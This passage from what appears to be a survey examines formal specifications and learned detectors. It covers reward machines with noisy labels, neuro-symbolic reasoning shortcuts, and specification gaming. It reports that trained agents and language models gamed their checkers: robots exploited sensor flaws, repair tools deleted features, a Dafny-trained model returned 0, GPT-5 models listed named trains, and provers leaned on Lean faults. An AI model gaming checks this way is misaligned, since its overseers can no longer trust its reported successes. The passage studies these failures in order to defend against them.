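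The method seems well suited to catching omissions, which are common. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that the most common fault in its failed translations, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a more systematic comparison, which checks that every clause of the request appears in the formula and vice versa.

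A wrong symbol can still go unnoticed when a formula is described in plain English. *GinSign* (2025) reports that an earlier translator, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure of warehouse instructions right every time, but only 38.8% of its formulas also attached every symbol to the right thing. If a formula refers to the wrong shelf and the description says only "the shelf", comparing the description with the request won't reveal the error, so the description has to identify the shelf in a way the user would recognise.

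### Asking the user

Unlike the other remedies, asking the user a question can bring out something they left out of the request. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that nl2spec, a tool for translating English into temporal logic, was right 86% of the time when it could resolve ambiguities interactively and 44% when it couldn't. That gain is much larger than those from the automatic methods, although the experiments aren't comparable. Asking questions can also make the translation worse, as when Qwen asked some and then added unwanted facts to a goal.

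A second translation can help choose which questions to ask the user. If two formulas disagree, a solver can often find a case where they give different results. For the ambiguous request to remove duplicates, the solver might produce a list with one repeated number, and the user would only have to choose between the two outputs. Dai and colleagues also found that disagreement between their two languages can reveal an ambiguous request.

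When the translations agree, a tool could instead ask about facts the goal doesn't mention, as the tea-making robot did. Planetarium's method of completing a goal finds the unmentioned facts that the goal already determines, so the tool could skip questions about those.

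## Checking the learned components that decide whether a symbol is true

Even if a user confirms every fact in a robot's goal, the robot still depends on its labelling function to tell which symbols are true at a given moment. In a simulated blocks world, the simulator supplies labels that are always right. On a real robot, the labelling function is usually a trained network that makes mistakes a reviewer can't find by reading the goal.

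### How a reward machine uses labels

Researchers who train robots on formal goals often write the goal as a reward machine, a small finite-state automaton. Named events move it from one state to another, and each move can give a reward. The current state records how far the task has progressed, so a reward machine can describe a task with several stages.

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot.

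| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gold yet | The robot digs up gold | Has gold | 0 |
| No gold yet | The robot reaches the depot | Finished | 0 |
| Has gold | The robot reaches the depot | Finished | 1 |

A reviewer can check these three lines in a minute, and they are right. But the robot can't reliably tell gold from other minerals.

Li and colleagues calculated the training rewards from the true labels, so the machine always gave the correct reward. But the robot, which didn't have those labels, had to act on a program's estimate of the machine's current state, based on an imperfect detector's output. One common way to make this estimate is thresholding, which treats a symbol as true whenever the detector gives it a probability of at least 50%. Another is independent updating, which keeps the probabilities and combines them as if every reading were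 a separate piece of evidence.

### Gold, a red light and an unvisited kitchen

Both methods can fail badly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the earlier work in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* and described what the trained robots did.

In the gold task, suppose the detector gives a square a 30% chance of containing gold. Independent updating raises the estimated chance that the robot has gold from 30% after one dig to 51% after two and 97% after ten. But every dig in the same square gives the same result, so the estimate should stay at 30%. Robots trained with independent updating dug in the same square repeatedly. Robots trained with thresholding often dug once at a worthless square that the detector gave a 60% chance of containing gold, then went straight to the depot.

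In another task, a car has to cross a junction to fetch a package and cross it again to get home. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the traffic light when it crosses in reverse. The light is usually red less than half the time, so thresholding always gives the result that the car did not run a red light. The penalty for running one comes only when the car gets home, and by then the estimate contains no record of the offence. The trained car often reversed through red lights.

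In the kitchen task, a cleaning robot must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen. Until then, an ideal detector would give each chore a probability of 1/3 at every step. Independent updating treats each step as a new one-in-three chance, so after *t* steps it puts the probability that a chore is done at 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. If the chores are independent, the probability it gives to all three being done is the cube of that.

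| Steps outside the kitchen | Estimate for one chore | Estimate for all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 4% |
| 5 | 87% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 95% |
| True probability at any step | 33% | 4% |

Opening the kitchen door had a small cost. The trained robot wandered around outside and never did the chores.

The percentages are calculated, but researchers have now observed all three behaviours in training. In 2022, Li and colleagues observed the repeated digging but only analysed the junction and the kitchen as examples. When they later trained agents on those two tasks, the method expected to fail did so on each. The 2024 paper reports observing both the reversing and the waiting. These experiments all used small simulated grids, so they don't show how often real robots would behave this way.

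The table shows what Li and colleagues saw with each method, including the remedy they propose.

| Task | Thresholding | Independent updating | Predicting the state directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Digs at one worthless square and leaves | Digs repeatedly in the same squares | Digs in several squares |
| Junction | Reverses through red lights | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Goes in and cleans | Stays outside | Goes in and cleans |

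Good behaviour doesn't prove that the estimates are right. In the kitchen task, thresholding worked because 1/3 is below 50%, so the estimate was that no chore had been done. That estimate was often false, but it sent the robot into the kitchen, where it could look.

### Predicting the state directly

The remedy is to train a network to predict the reward machine's state directly from the robot's whole history. Such a network can learn that waiting doesn't make a chore more likely to be done. For the gold task, Li and colleagues used a simpler version that updates the estimate only the first time the robot digs in a square.

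In the other tasks, including one where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, the predictor was trained on 2,000 episodes with true labels. Agents using it did about as well as agents that always had the true labels. Agents that ignored the reward machine and learned from their history alone made little progress.

This remedy gives up some of the benefits of symbols. The predictor works for only one reward machine, so a new goal needs a new predictor, whereas a detector for "red light" could serve many goals. A reviewer also has less to inspect, because the predictor may not report whether it recognised gold. The predictor also needs true labels for every stage of the task, including rare ones. Li and colleagues warn that it may perform poorly when some events rarely appear in the training data.

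General-purpose models may reduce the work of building detectors. GPT-4o, when asked for the colour of the relevant cell in pictures of the junction, was nearly as useful as a detector the researchers had trained themselves. But better labels wouldn't have helped with the reversing car, because the picture didn't show the light.

### When nobody has the true labels

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) studies robots that never get the true labels, even in training, but do find out whether each attempt succeeded. Its program, Prob-IRM, learns the reward machine itself from these outcomes and the noisy labels.

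One of their examples shows how misleading an accurate sensor can be. An office has 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. A sensor fires in 99% of readings taken at a coffee machine and in 1% of readings taken elsewhere. In 10,800 readings spread evenly over the office, it would fire 198 times at a coffee machine and 106 times elsewhere, so when it fires, the chance that the robot is at a coffee machine is only about 65%.

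Prob-IRM uses independent updating, so it has the same flaw that kept the cleaning robot out of the kitchen. If the robot walks into a wall and stays in the same cell, two more identical readings raise the estimate from 65% to 96%. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but report that it had little effect in their experiments. That may depend on the task, since the cleaning robot benefited from waiting instead of opening a door.

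With one or two noisy sensors, Prob-IRM usually did about as well as a correct, hand-written reward machine. A method that treated the sensors' labels as correct did well in most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. With sensors that were right 80% of the time, robots could learn to visit up to three places in order, but performance declined with four and fell sharply with five.

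The most surprising result was that Prob-IRM's learned machine did better than the correct one on a task in which a robot had to fetch coffee and take it to an office, with noise in all the relevant sensors. At every step, there was a small chance that false readings would move the correct machine to its final state, ending the attempt before the robot had delivered the coffee. These chances added up over many steps, but more slowly in the learned machine. A reviewer who compared the two machines on paper would probably have chosen the correct one, even though it performed worse.

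One false positive is enough to satisfy any goal that something should "eventually" happen. If a detector for *delivered* gives a false positive on 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63%. Requiring several positive readings in a row helps if the errors are independent, but not if the same shadow causes a false positive every time.

### Symbols that mean something else

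A detector can also learn the wrong meaning for a symbol. This happens in neuro-symbolic predictors, in which a network turns an image into symbols and fixed rules turn the symbols into an answer. Developers often train the whole system only on correct answers, because labelling every symbol in every image takes far more work. The network must then learn what each symbol stands for from those answers.

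Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the network has learned the two symbols the wrong way round.

| Scene | Symbols with the right meanings | Symbols swapped | Answer in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | go |
| Pedestrian only | *pedestrian* | *red light* | stop |
| Red light only | *red light* | *pedestrian* | stop |
| Both | both | both | stop |

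The car makes the right decision every time, so neither its training score nor a test drive would reveal the swap. Suppose an engineer then reuses the symbols in an ambulance that may pass a red light in an emergency but must stop for pedestrians. When someone steps into the road during an emergency, the network outputs *red light* and the ambulance keeps going.

Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of learned symbols that gets the best possible training score without matching the intended meanings. In the paper's version of the driving example, the network classifies pedestrians as red lights.

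The names make the problem harder to notice. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026) that people naturally assume a symbol called *pedestrian* means "pedestrian", because in an ordinary logic program the author decides what each symbol means. If the symbols were swapped, the car's explanation for stopping would also be false, and a proof that the car always stops when *pedestrian* is true would not show that it stops for actual pedestrians.

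### Four conditions for a shortcut

Marconato and colleagues identify four things that determine which shortcuts are possible: the rules, the training data, the training objective and the structure of the network. They also give a formula for how many ways of assigning symbols to scenes produce the right answer throughout training.

For the driving rule, the possible assignments of symbols to scenes can be counted by hand. A scene with neither a pedestrian nor a red light must produce no symbols, or the car would stop. Each of the other three kinds of scene can produce *pedestrian*, *red light* or both, because the car stops in every case. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, only one of which is right. Changing one condition at a time changes the total.

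| Condition | Change to the example | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The car must also learn the ambulance rule | 4 |
| Training data | No training scene has both a pedestrian and a red light | 36 |
| Objective | Each kind of scene must produce different symbols | 6 |
| Structure | Each symbol can depend only on its own object | 1 |

The ambulance rule helps because it requires the *pedestrian* symbol to be right in every scene, but the *red light* symbol may still also come on for pedestrians. Leaving out a kind of scene makes the problem worse because nothing then constrains the network's output on scenes of that kind.

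More data alone won't always remove a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues used three methods to train networks to say whether the sum of three binary digits was odd or even, with every possible combination in the training data. They trained until each method had produced 30 accurate models, all of which had learned a shortcut. In a similar test on adding two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% of the models had learned one. When they made each symbol depend only on its own digit, no model learned a shortcut in either test.

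That restriction was not enough when the data was incomplete. In another task, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each with two even or two odd digits. The networks could exchange even digits for odd ones and still get the sum of every training pair right.

The table shows results for DeepProbLog, one of the three methods. F1 is a score out of 100, and both missed and false detections lower it. The "balance term" rewards the network for using all the symbols about equally often, and the "reconstruction term" rewards it for keeping enough information to redraw the image.

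| Task | Training | F1 for answers | F1 for symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding even or odd digits | Answers only | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| | Symbol labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| | Symbol labels and balance term | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| | Symbol labels, balance and reconstruction terms | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Arithmetic on a few pairs of digits | Addition only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| | Multiplication only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| | Addition and multiplication together | 100.0 | 99.8 |
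| Choosing actions in real driving scenes | Answers only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| | Balance term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| | Symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Learning two arithmetic operations together worked very well, which suggests that developers should train the same symbols on several rules where they can. But that requires a second task that depends on the same symbols in a different way, and many projects don't have one.

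The driving results, which come from real scenes with 21 symbols, are more worrying. Training with symbol labels made the system much better at predicting symbols but slightly worse at choosing actions. A developer who picked the system with the best driving score would have rejected the one that predicted symbols best. The labels didn't help with left turns because many of them were wrong.

In an August 2026 review of the field, Marconato and colleagues say that nobody has yet found an effective way to prevent shortcuts without a lot of labelling.

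### Counting shortcuts before training

A reviewer can look for possible shortcuts before anyone trains the network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a solver to list every meaning the rules allow.

Their simplest example has four network outputs, which should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only rules are that the first and fourth must add up to 3, and so must the second and third. If each output stands for a different digit, eight assignments satisfy both rules:

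- 0, 1, 2, 3 (the intended one)
- 0, 2, 1, 3
- 3, 1, 2, 0
- 3, 2, 1, 0
- 1, 0, 3, 2
- 1, 3, 0, 2
- 2, 0, 3, 1
- 2, 3, 0, 1

Seven of the eight assignments are shortcuts, but two well-chosen labels rule them all out. Learning that the first output means 0 leaves only the top two assignments, and learning that the second means 1 leaves the intended one. If the reviewer asked about the fourth output instead of the second, the answer would rule nothing out, because the rules already determine that it is 3.

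Takemura and colleagues show that swapping each pair of symbols and checking whether the rules still hold is not enough, because three symbols can change places in a circle. For example, the rules for a traffic light might be that amber follows green, red follows amber and green follows red. Swapping any two names breaks these rules, but they all still hold if a network labels green as "amber", amber as "red" and red as "green".

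The solver lists such cases for small sets of rules. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large set. The solver normally searches only for cases where each output has a different meaning. Under that restriction, the driving rule has one shortcut, the full swap. The 27 assignments counted earlier include 26 shortcuts because they allow *red light* to come on for both kinds of object. A reviewer who uses the solver should therefore include overlapping meanings in the search. The results show which meanings the rules permit, but they don't predict which one a particular network will learn.

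### When a term stops referring to anything

All these checks assume that the symbol has a settled meaning for the detector to match. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes how a symbol can lose that meaning. An agent's goal may use terms from its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, those terms may not correspond to anything in the new one, and the goal is then no longer well defined.

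Suppose a robot's goal is *door-closed*, and its model distinguishes only open and closed doors. An improved model also distinguishes latched doors from doors that are shut but unlatched. De Blanc considered carrying an agent's preferences from one model to another by matching states that behave alike. That works for a latched door, but an unlatched one looks closed and opens at a push, so its behaviour doesn't settle whether it counts as closed. Someone who wants to keep the heat in would say it does, while someone worried about burglars would say it doesn't.

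An ordinary software update can cause a mild version of this problem. If a supplier retrains the detector for *delivered* so that a parcel left with a neighbour counts, the robot's goal changes even though nobody has edited the formula. A reviewer should record each detector's version alongside the goal and repeat the tests whenever a detector changes.

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth raised a related difficulty. He argued that people mostly care about things in their own models of the world that nobody observes directly. For example, someone may want a friend to be happy, not just to look happy. Wentworth also asked what an AI should do for a person who wants ghosts to be happy if ghosts don't exist.

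Labelled examples can't fully solve this problem because labellers can record only what they can see. They might label every photograph of a parcel on a doorstep *delivered*, though the customer wanted to receive the parcel and a thief may have taken it a minute later. A detector that agreed with every label would still not detect whether the customer received the parcel. The difficulty is slight for "block A is on block B" but serious for "the patient is comfortable". A written goal at least lists its symbols, so a reviewer can check whether anybody could observe each one.

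### Tests for a reviewer

The list of symbols also lets a reviewer test the detectors one at a time. The most direct test is to collect labelled examples for each symbol and count the detector's mistakes. The examples should include scenes in which the goal gives the same answer whichever symbol is true, such as a scene with a pedestrian but no red light, because checking only the goal's answer there would miss swapped symbols. Missed events and false alarms need separate counts, because a detector for a rare event can be right 99% of the time even if a third of its alarms are false.

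If a detector makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen examples, its true error rate could still be about 1%. The examples should also come from the trained robot's own runs, because these may include situations that random movement seldom produces. A trained car, for example, may reverse through a junction on every trip.

A reviewer can test for shortcuts by reusing the symbols in a rule that depends on them differently. Without needing a new vehicle, a program can apply the ambulance rule to recorded images and compare its answers with those of people who looked at the same images. If the rules are simple enough, a solver can list the meanings the symbols could still have, and the reviewer can choose a rule that gives different answers under those meanings.

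The reviewer should also search for behaviour that raises the detector's output without making the event happen. This is easiest in a simulator, which has the true labels. A search program can look for runs in which the estimate for *chores-done* is high but the chores are not done. It would find the kitchen robot's trick within ten steps of doing nothing. Engineers can run the same kind of search against a learned reward model.

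A few simple behaviours are worth trying by hand before setting up a search: standing still, repeating an action, pointing the camera elsewhere and approaching from behind. Trying these would have exposed all three failures that Li and colleagues found. A proof that assumes the sensor works offers no protection against a robot that can block it.

Outside a simulator, the reviewer needs a second source of evidence that the robot can't affect in the same way. For example, a scale under the delivery shelf could confirm what the camera shows. If the robot is also trained against the scale, it may learn to put something else on the shelf, so the reviewer should keep at least one check out of training.

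## Synthesising or training programs against a formal specification

A programmer given a loose specification will often still write the program the user wanted, because they can guess what the program is for. A search program relies only on the specification, so it returns whatever program satisfies it, even if the user wanted something else.

Suppose one candidate program in a million does what the user wanted, and one in a thousand meets the specification but is useless. A search that tries candidates at random and stops at the first pass will return a useless one about 999 times in 1,000. A faster computer will find a passing program sooner, but the odds stay the same. If the useless programs are also shorter, as they often are, a search that tries short programs first will return them even more often.

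Training a model against a loose specification makes this worse, because each useless program that passes earns a reward and the model then produces more like it. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, demonstrated this on a small scale with deliberately faulty answer checkers. The search had access only to the scores, not to the checkers' code. In 94 of 100 runs against the maths checker, it needed at most two tries to find a wrong answer that passed. When a search kept and varied the highest-scoring answers, the average reward reached 97%, but a stricter checker accepted only 15% of those answers. When the stricter checker gave the rewards, the average reward and the acceptance rate were both 76%. Because Ray introduced the faults and supplied the pool of possible answers, the experiment shows how feedback amplifies a fault but doesn't measure how common such faults are.

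### Repairs that deleted the feature

Researchers in automatic program repair had this problem long before language models wrote much code. A repair program takes faulty software and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and changes the code until every test passes. The tests play the same role in the search as a formal specification, though they aren't one.

In early results, the repair program GenProg reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches from GenProg and two similar programs, RSRepair and AE.

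| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Gave the right output on every test | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Of these, equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Defects correctly repaired | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

Most of the patches didn't even give the right output on the tests they had passed. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. The patched version of the programming language PHP ran its own test script, and a crash could count as a pass.

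Of the 181 patches that gave the right output, 163 (90%) removed functionality, for example by deleting a block of code or returning early. Such patches can pass the tests when the failing test is the only one that uses a feature. One defect in libtiff was a faulty check for numbers too large. The patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair program that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for three, so it did at least as well as the other programs. Running a program that can't do the job is a useful way to test a specification, because if it scores as well as a program that is supposed to do the job, the score doesn't measure whether the job was done.

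Better tests didn't lead GenProg to correct patches. When the researchers corrected the scripts and added tests that exposed the faulty patches, GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. The researchers suggest that GenProg either couldn't express the correct repairs or couldn't find them.

The field changed its standards after this. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that most patches accepted by many such systems fail on cases outside the tests. Researchers now distinguish *plausible* patches, which pass the tests, from *correct* ones, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020). They have mostly worked on generating more tests, and some have trained models to predict which plausible patches are correct.

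### Training a model with Dafny's verifier as the reward

Unlike a set of tests, a postcondition covers every allowed input, but that doesn't help if the postcondition itself is loose.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write Dafny programs. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming problems, with 618 used for training and 265 held back for validation. Each task gave the model an English description and a formal specification. During training, the model wrote eight programs for each task. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed the preconditions or postconditions, or told Dafny to skip the proof.

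The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 2.2% to a peak of 58.1% and ended the run at 53.9%. These figures include the partial credit for compiling, so at the peak the model verified between 53% and 58% of the tasks.

Tan then read the model's programs for five validation tasks that the training software had logged. One task, Cowbell Packing, had the postcondition `result >= 0`, and the body of the model's program was `result := 0;`. This program verifies, but it returns 0 for every input.

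In another task, the model had to calculate how much of a farm remained. The specification defined a function, `RemainingFarmArea`, as a × b − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal that function's output. The model's program just called the function.

Tan classes both as specification hacking, but they are different kinds of failure, because only the cowbell task has a wrong goal. Someone who asked for the remaining area of a 20 by 10 farm would get 171, which is right according to the function. The farm task is a poor exercise because it contains its own answer, so a model trained on it learns little about programming.

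The rule against changing the specification didn't help with either task, because the model hadn't changed it. Tan also defines a "hack rate", the share of verified programs that altered the specification or bypassed the proof. The cowbell program did neither, so it counts as a legitimate success by that measure.

The training method probably made the loose tasks more influential. It compares programs written for the same task, so the model learns from a task only if some of those programs earn more reward than others. Tan gives the chance of a mixed result as 1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ, where each of K programs passes with probability p and there is no partial credit. With eight programs, this is about 8% for a task the model passes 1% of the time and 94% for one it passes 30% of the time. Early in training, a weak model is much more likely to pass a loose task like Cowbell Packing by luck than a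 task with a demanding specification, so it learns mostly from the loose tasks.

### Fewer tasks and lower scores

Tan next tried to remove the bad tasks, this time starting with all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark that includes the APPS problems. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task's difficulty, how well the specification matched the English, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. The filter kept 1,149 tasks.

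Only 196 of the 677 APPS tasks (29%) passed the filter, compared with 58% of the tasks from other sources, so the original experiment had used an unusually poor source. The filter also removed tasks for being too easy, so these figures aren't error rates. It relied on a language model's ratings, so some loose specifications probably remain.

The table compares the original run with two later ones on the filtered tasks. In the last run, the model received Dafny's error messages and could try again. The first two rows show average rewards, while the last shows the share of tasks verified within four attempts.

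| Tasks | Model size | Attempts per task | Before training | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, unfiltered | 7 billion | 1 | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered | 7 billion | 1 | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered, with error messages | 30 billion | up to 4 | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

In the thesis's summary, Tan describes an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, the final scores of the last two runs. Tan acknowledges that this isn't a controlled comparison, since the model, number of attempts and scoring all changed. The rise from 5.4% to 31.1% within the last run is a fairer measure of what training achieved.

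Very little of that improvement came from the model correcting its mistakes. Of 90 successes in the validation logs, 87 were on the first attempt. In the training logs, after a failed first attempt, the model went on to submit empty or almost empty code about half the time.

Filtering made the scores more meaningful but gave the model fewer successes to learn from. Tan concludes that the choice of tasks is effectively part of the reward. Checking only the scoring program therefore leaves part of the training objective unchecked.

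### When the model writes the specification

A model can also be trained to write a specification for a fixed program. Passing the verifier is then even weaker evidence that the output is good, because every program satisfies the postcondition `true`.

*SpecRL* rewards a specification in stages: 0.05 if the software can extract Dafny code from the model's answer, 0.15 more if the code compiles, 0.30 more if the program verifies, and up to 0.50 more for rejecting wrong outputs. Without a further rule, an empty specification would earn 0.50 for passing the first three stages, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would earn only 0.20. A model that often failed at proofs could therefore learn to write empty specifications, so *SpecRL* gives a reward of 0 to specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false`.

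That rule catches obviously empty specifications, and the wrong outputs are meant to expose weak ones. For example, one program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Its weak specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every item. The stronger one also requires the result to be one of the items, and allows empty lists.

| List | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
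|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty | 99 | accepts | accepts |

If both verify, the weak specification scores 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. The model can still raise its score by adding that the result for an empty list is −1.

A reward without these steps can reach its maximum before the specification is complete. For a method that reports whether a list contains a name, the reference specification required only that the name be in the list if the method returns "found", so a method that never finds anything would satisfy it. An earlier kind of reward gave full marks to any specification provably at least as strong as the reference. A model trained that way added a condition about the first item in the list and could not increase its reward any further. The model trained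 with *SpecRL* wrote a specification covering every item, which rejected all eight wrong outputs, compared with two for the reference.

The improvement was modest. On long programs from programming contests, with eight attempts at each, a 7-billion-parameter model verified 16.8% of the programs, up from 11.2% before this training. Its specifications rejected 27.0% of the wrong outputs, up from 21.4%. The paper's summary reports these as relative gains of about 50% and 26%, which could obscure the fact that the specifications still failed to reject 73% of the wrong outputs.

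The researchers also removed parts of the reward in tests on a smaller model. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the share of wrong outputs rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for verifying, that share rose to 29.4%, but the model verified fewer programs than before the training. A postcondition can reject more wrong outputs by also rejecting right ones, and in the extreme case, `false` rejects every output, so each half of the reward is needed to prevent a way of gaming the other.

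Using a specification can also expose its weaknesses. When one method calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using the called method's specification, not its code. If the specification for "largest number" doesn't say that the result comes from the list, Dafny can't verify a caller that depends on this. A developer who investigates the failed proof may find the missing condition.

### Lists instead of rules

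In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked them to write a logical rule that covered every eastbound train and no westbound one. A rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car" can meet this condition, but so can a list of the eastbound trains.

Some models wrote such lists. GPT-5 mini stated that train0 goes east, train1 goes east, and so on up to train9. GPT-5 once wrote a list that looked more like a rule, saying that a train goes east if it has one of several individually named cars. A reviewer who skimmed that answer could easily miss that it was a list.

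To detect the lists automatically, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars but left their colours and other features alone. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. The test doesn't require anyone to know the intended rule.

Each model attempted 1,000 tasks. The table covers the hardest 250 tasks for three of the models. Its last column, the score under the original checker, is the sum of the other two columns.

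| Model | Passed with a real rule | Passed only under the old names | Passed the original checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | under 1% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

The original checker would have ranked the models in the wrong order, with the worst one first.

GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. The researchers suggest that the model uses some of the extra computation to find ways around the checker. But on the hardest tasks, its success rate with real rules also rose from 8% to 44%, so most of the extra effort may have been useful.

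They also argue that training with automatic checkers as the reward causes the shortcuts, since models trained without such rewards took none. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models had this kind of training but took no shortcuts. The third had more of it and took 13.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the original checker as the reward and one with the renaming check. With the original checker, the scores before and after renaming rose together for about 250 steps and then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check, the two scores stayed together throughout.

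Renaming the trains catches only lists that identify them by name. A model could instead describe each eastbound train in enough detail to single it out, and a list of those descriptions would still pass the check. Testing the rule on trains the model hasn't seen would probably expose such a list.

### Stricter checking of proofs

Developers train mathematical provers in much the same way, rewarding proofs that Lean accepts. If Lean has a fault, training can reward proofs that depend on it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a trained prover, depended on such a fault. Lean had reported success even though its kernel had not checked the theorems in the normal way. Lean's developers have since fixed the fault.

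Three proofs don't show that the prover had learned to look for the fault. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect trained provers to exploit any loophole that increases their reward, and they recommend using the strictest available checks during training as well as on the final results.

In May 2025, Jason Rute proposed that Lean adopt an officially supported tool for checking proofs more strictly (Zulip Chat Archive). By December, Lean's developers had released a tool called comparator. In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Rute (2025) described it as a beta version at best, but needed for proofs supplied by AI. The Lean Language Reference now tells readers to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. It describes four levels of checking, each adding to the protection of the one before.

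| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Look for blue ticks in the editor | Detects unfinished steps in the theorem itself |
| List the axioms | Detects unfinished or assumed steps in anything the theorem depends on |
| Check the stored proofs again with lean4checker | Detects code that added a theorem without a proper check |
| Use comparator | Builds the proof in isolation and compares its statement with a trusted copy |

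Faults found in 2026 show why the higher levels matter. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with blue ticks beside it. The fault was in how Lean handles pieces of text, not in the kernel. Another fault was in the kernel, but according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), it didn't affect comparator.

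The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the kernel fault behind the supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture affected comparator. A second, independently written checker is the natural protection against such a fault, though the supposed disproof also passed an out-of-date version of one. Reservoir's *lean eval*, a benchmark for provers, uses both comparator and a second checker. The Lean Kernel Arena compares independent checkers by running them on proofs they should accept and proofs they should reject.

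People looking for faults used GPT-5.6 models to help find both the text-handling fault and the first of these kernel faults. AI can therefore help developers repair a checker before a prover in training finds the fault.

### Easy to understand but easy to miss

The exploits were hard to dispute once somebody read them. Anyone who sees `result := 0` next to `result >= 0` can tell what went wrong, and rerunning the verifier gives the same result. This is an advantage of a written goal, because a reviewer can point to the exact condition that was too loose. Tan also found warning signs in the logs, where accepted programs became very short and the model kept producing nearly identical code.

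The rise from 2.2% to 58.1% looked like a success and gave no reason to suspect a problem. The final score was also higher than the 36.9% that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had achieved on tasks from the same source, though Tan offers that figure only as rough context. Tan's diagnosis rests on five of the 265 validation tasks. Those five show that the problem existed but not how much of the rise it explains.

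People are also less likely to check a program labelled "repaired" or "verified". Qi and colleagues quote later papers that accepted GenProg's 55 reported repairs as genuine. Another study had found that people could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort, which is much less surprising if most of the patches just removed code.

A test like Kali could have caught the cowbell task before training. For each task that returns a number, a developer could submit a program that always returns 0, and for each task that returns a list, one that always returns an empty list. Any task that accepts such a program should be reviewed. Testing Tan's 883 tasks this way would have taken fewer than 1,000 runs of the verifier, compared with about 200,000 during training. This test would miss subtler gaps, which mutation testing is better at finding.

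### Changing the specification or the model

Strict proof checking protects the program that applies the specification, whereas other defences change what counts as a correct answer or discourage the model from particular behaviour.

| Defence | Acts on | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove tasks with loose specifications | Specification | Returning 0 when any non-negative number passes | Loose tasks that the filter rates as faithful |
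| Check a rule after renaming the objects | Specification | Lists of named cases | Lists of detailed descriptions |
| Reward a specification for rejecting wrong outputs | Model | Weak specifications | Wrong outputs nobody thought of |
| Give no reward for empty specifications | Model | `ensures true` | Specifications that are almost empty |
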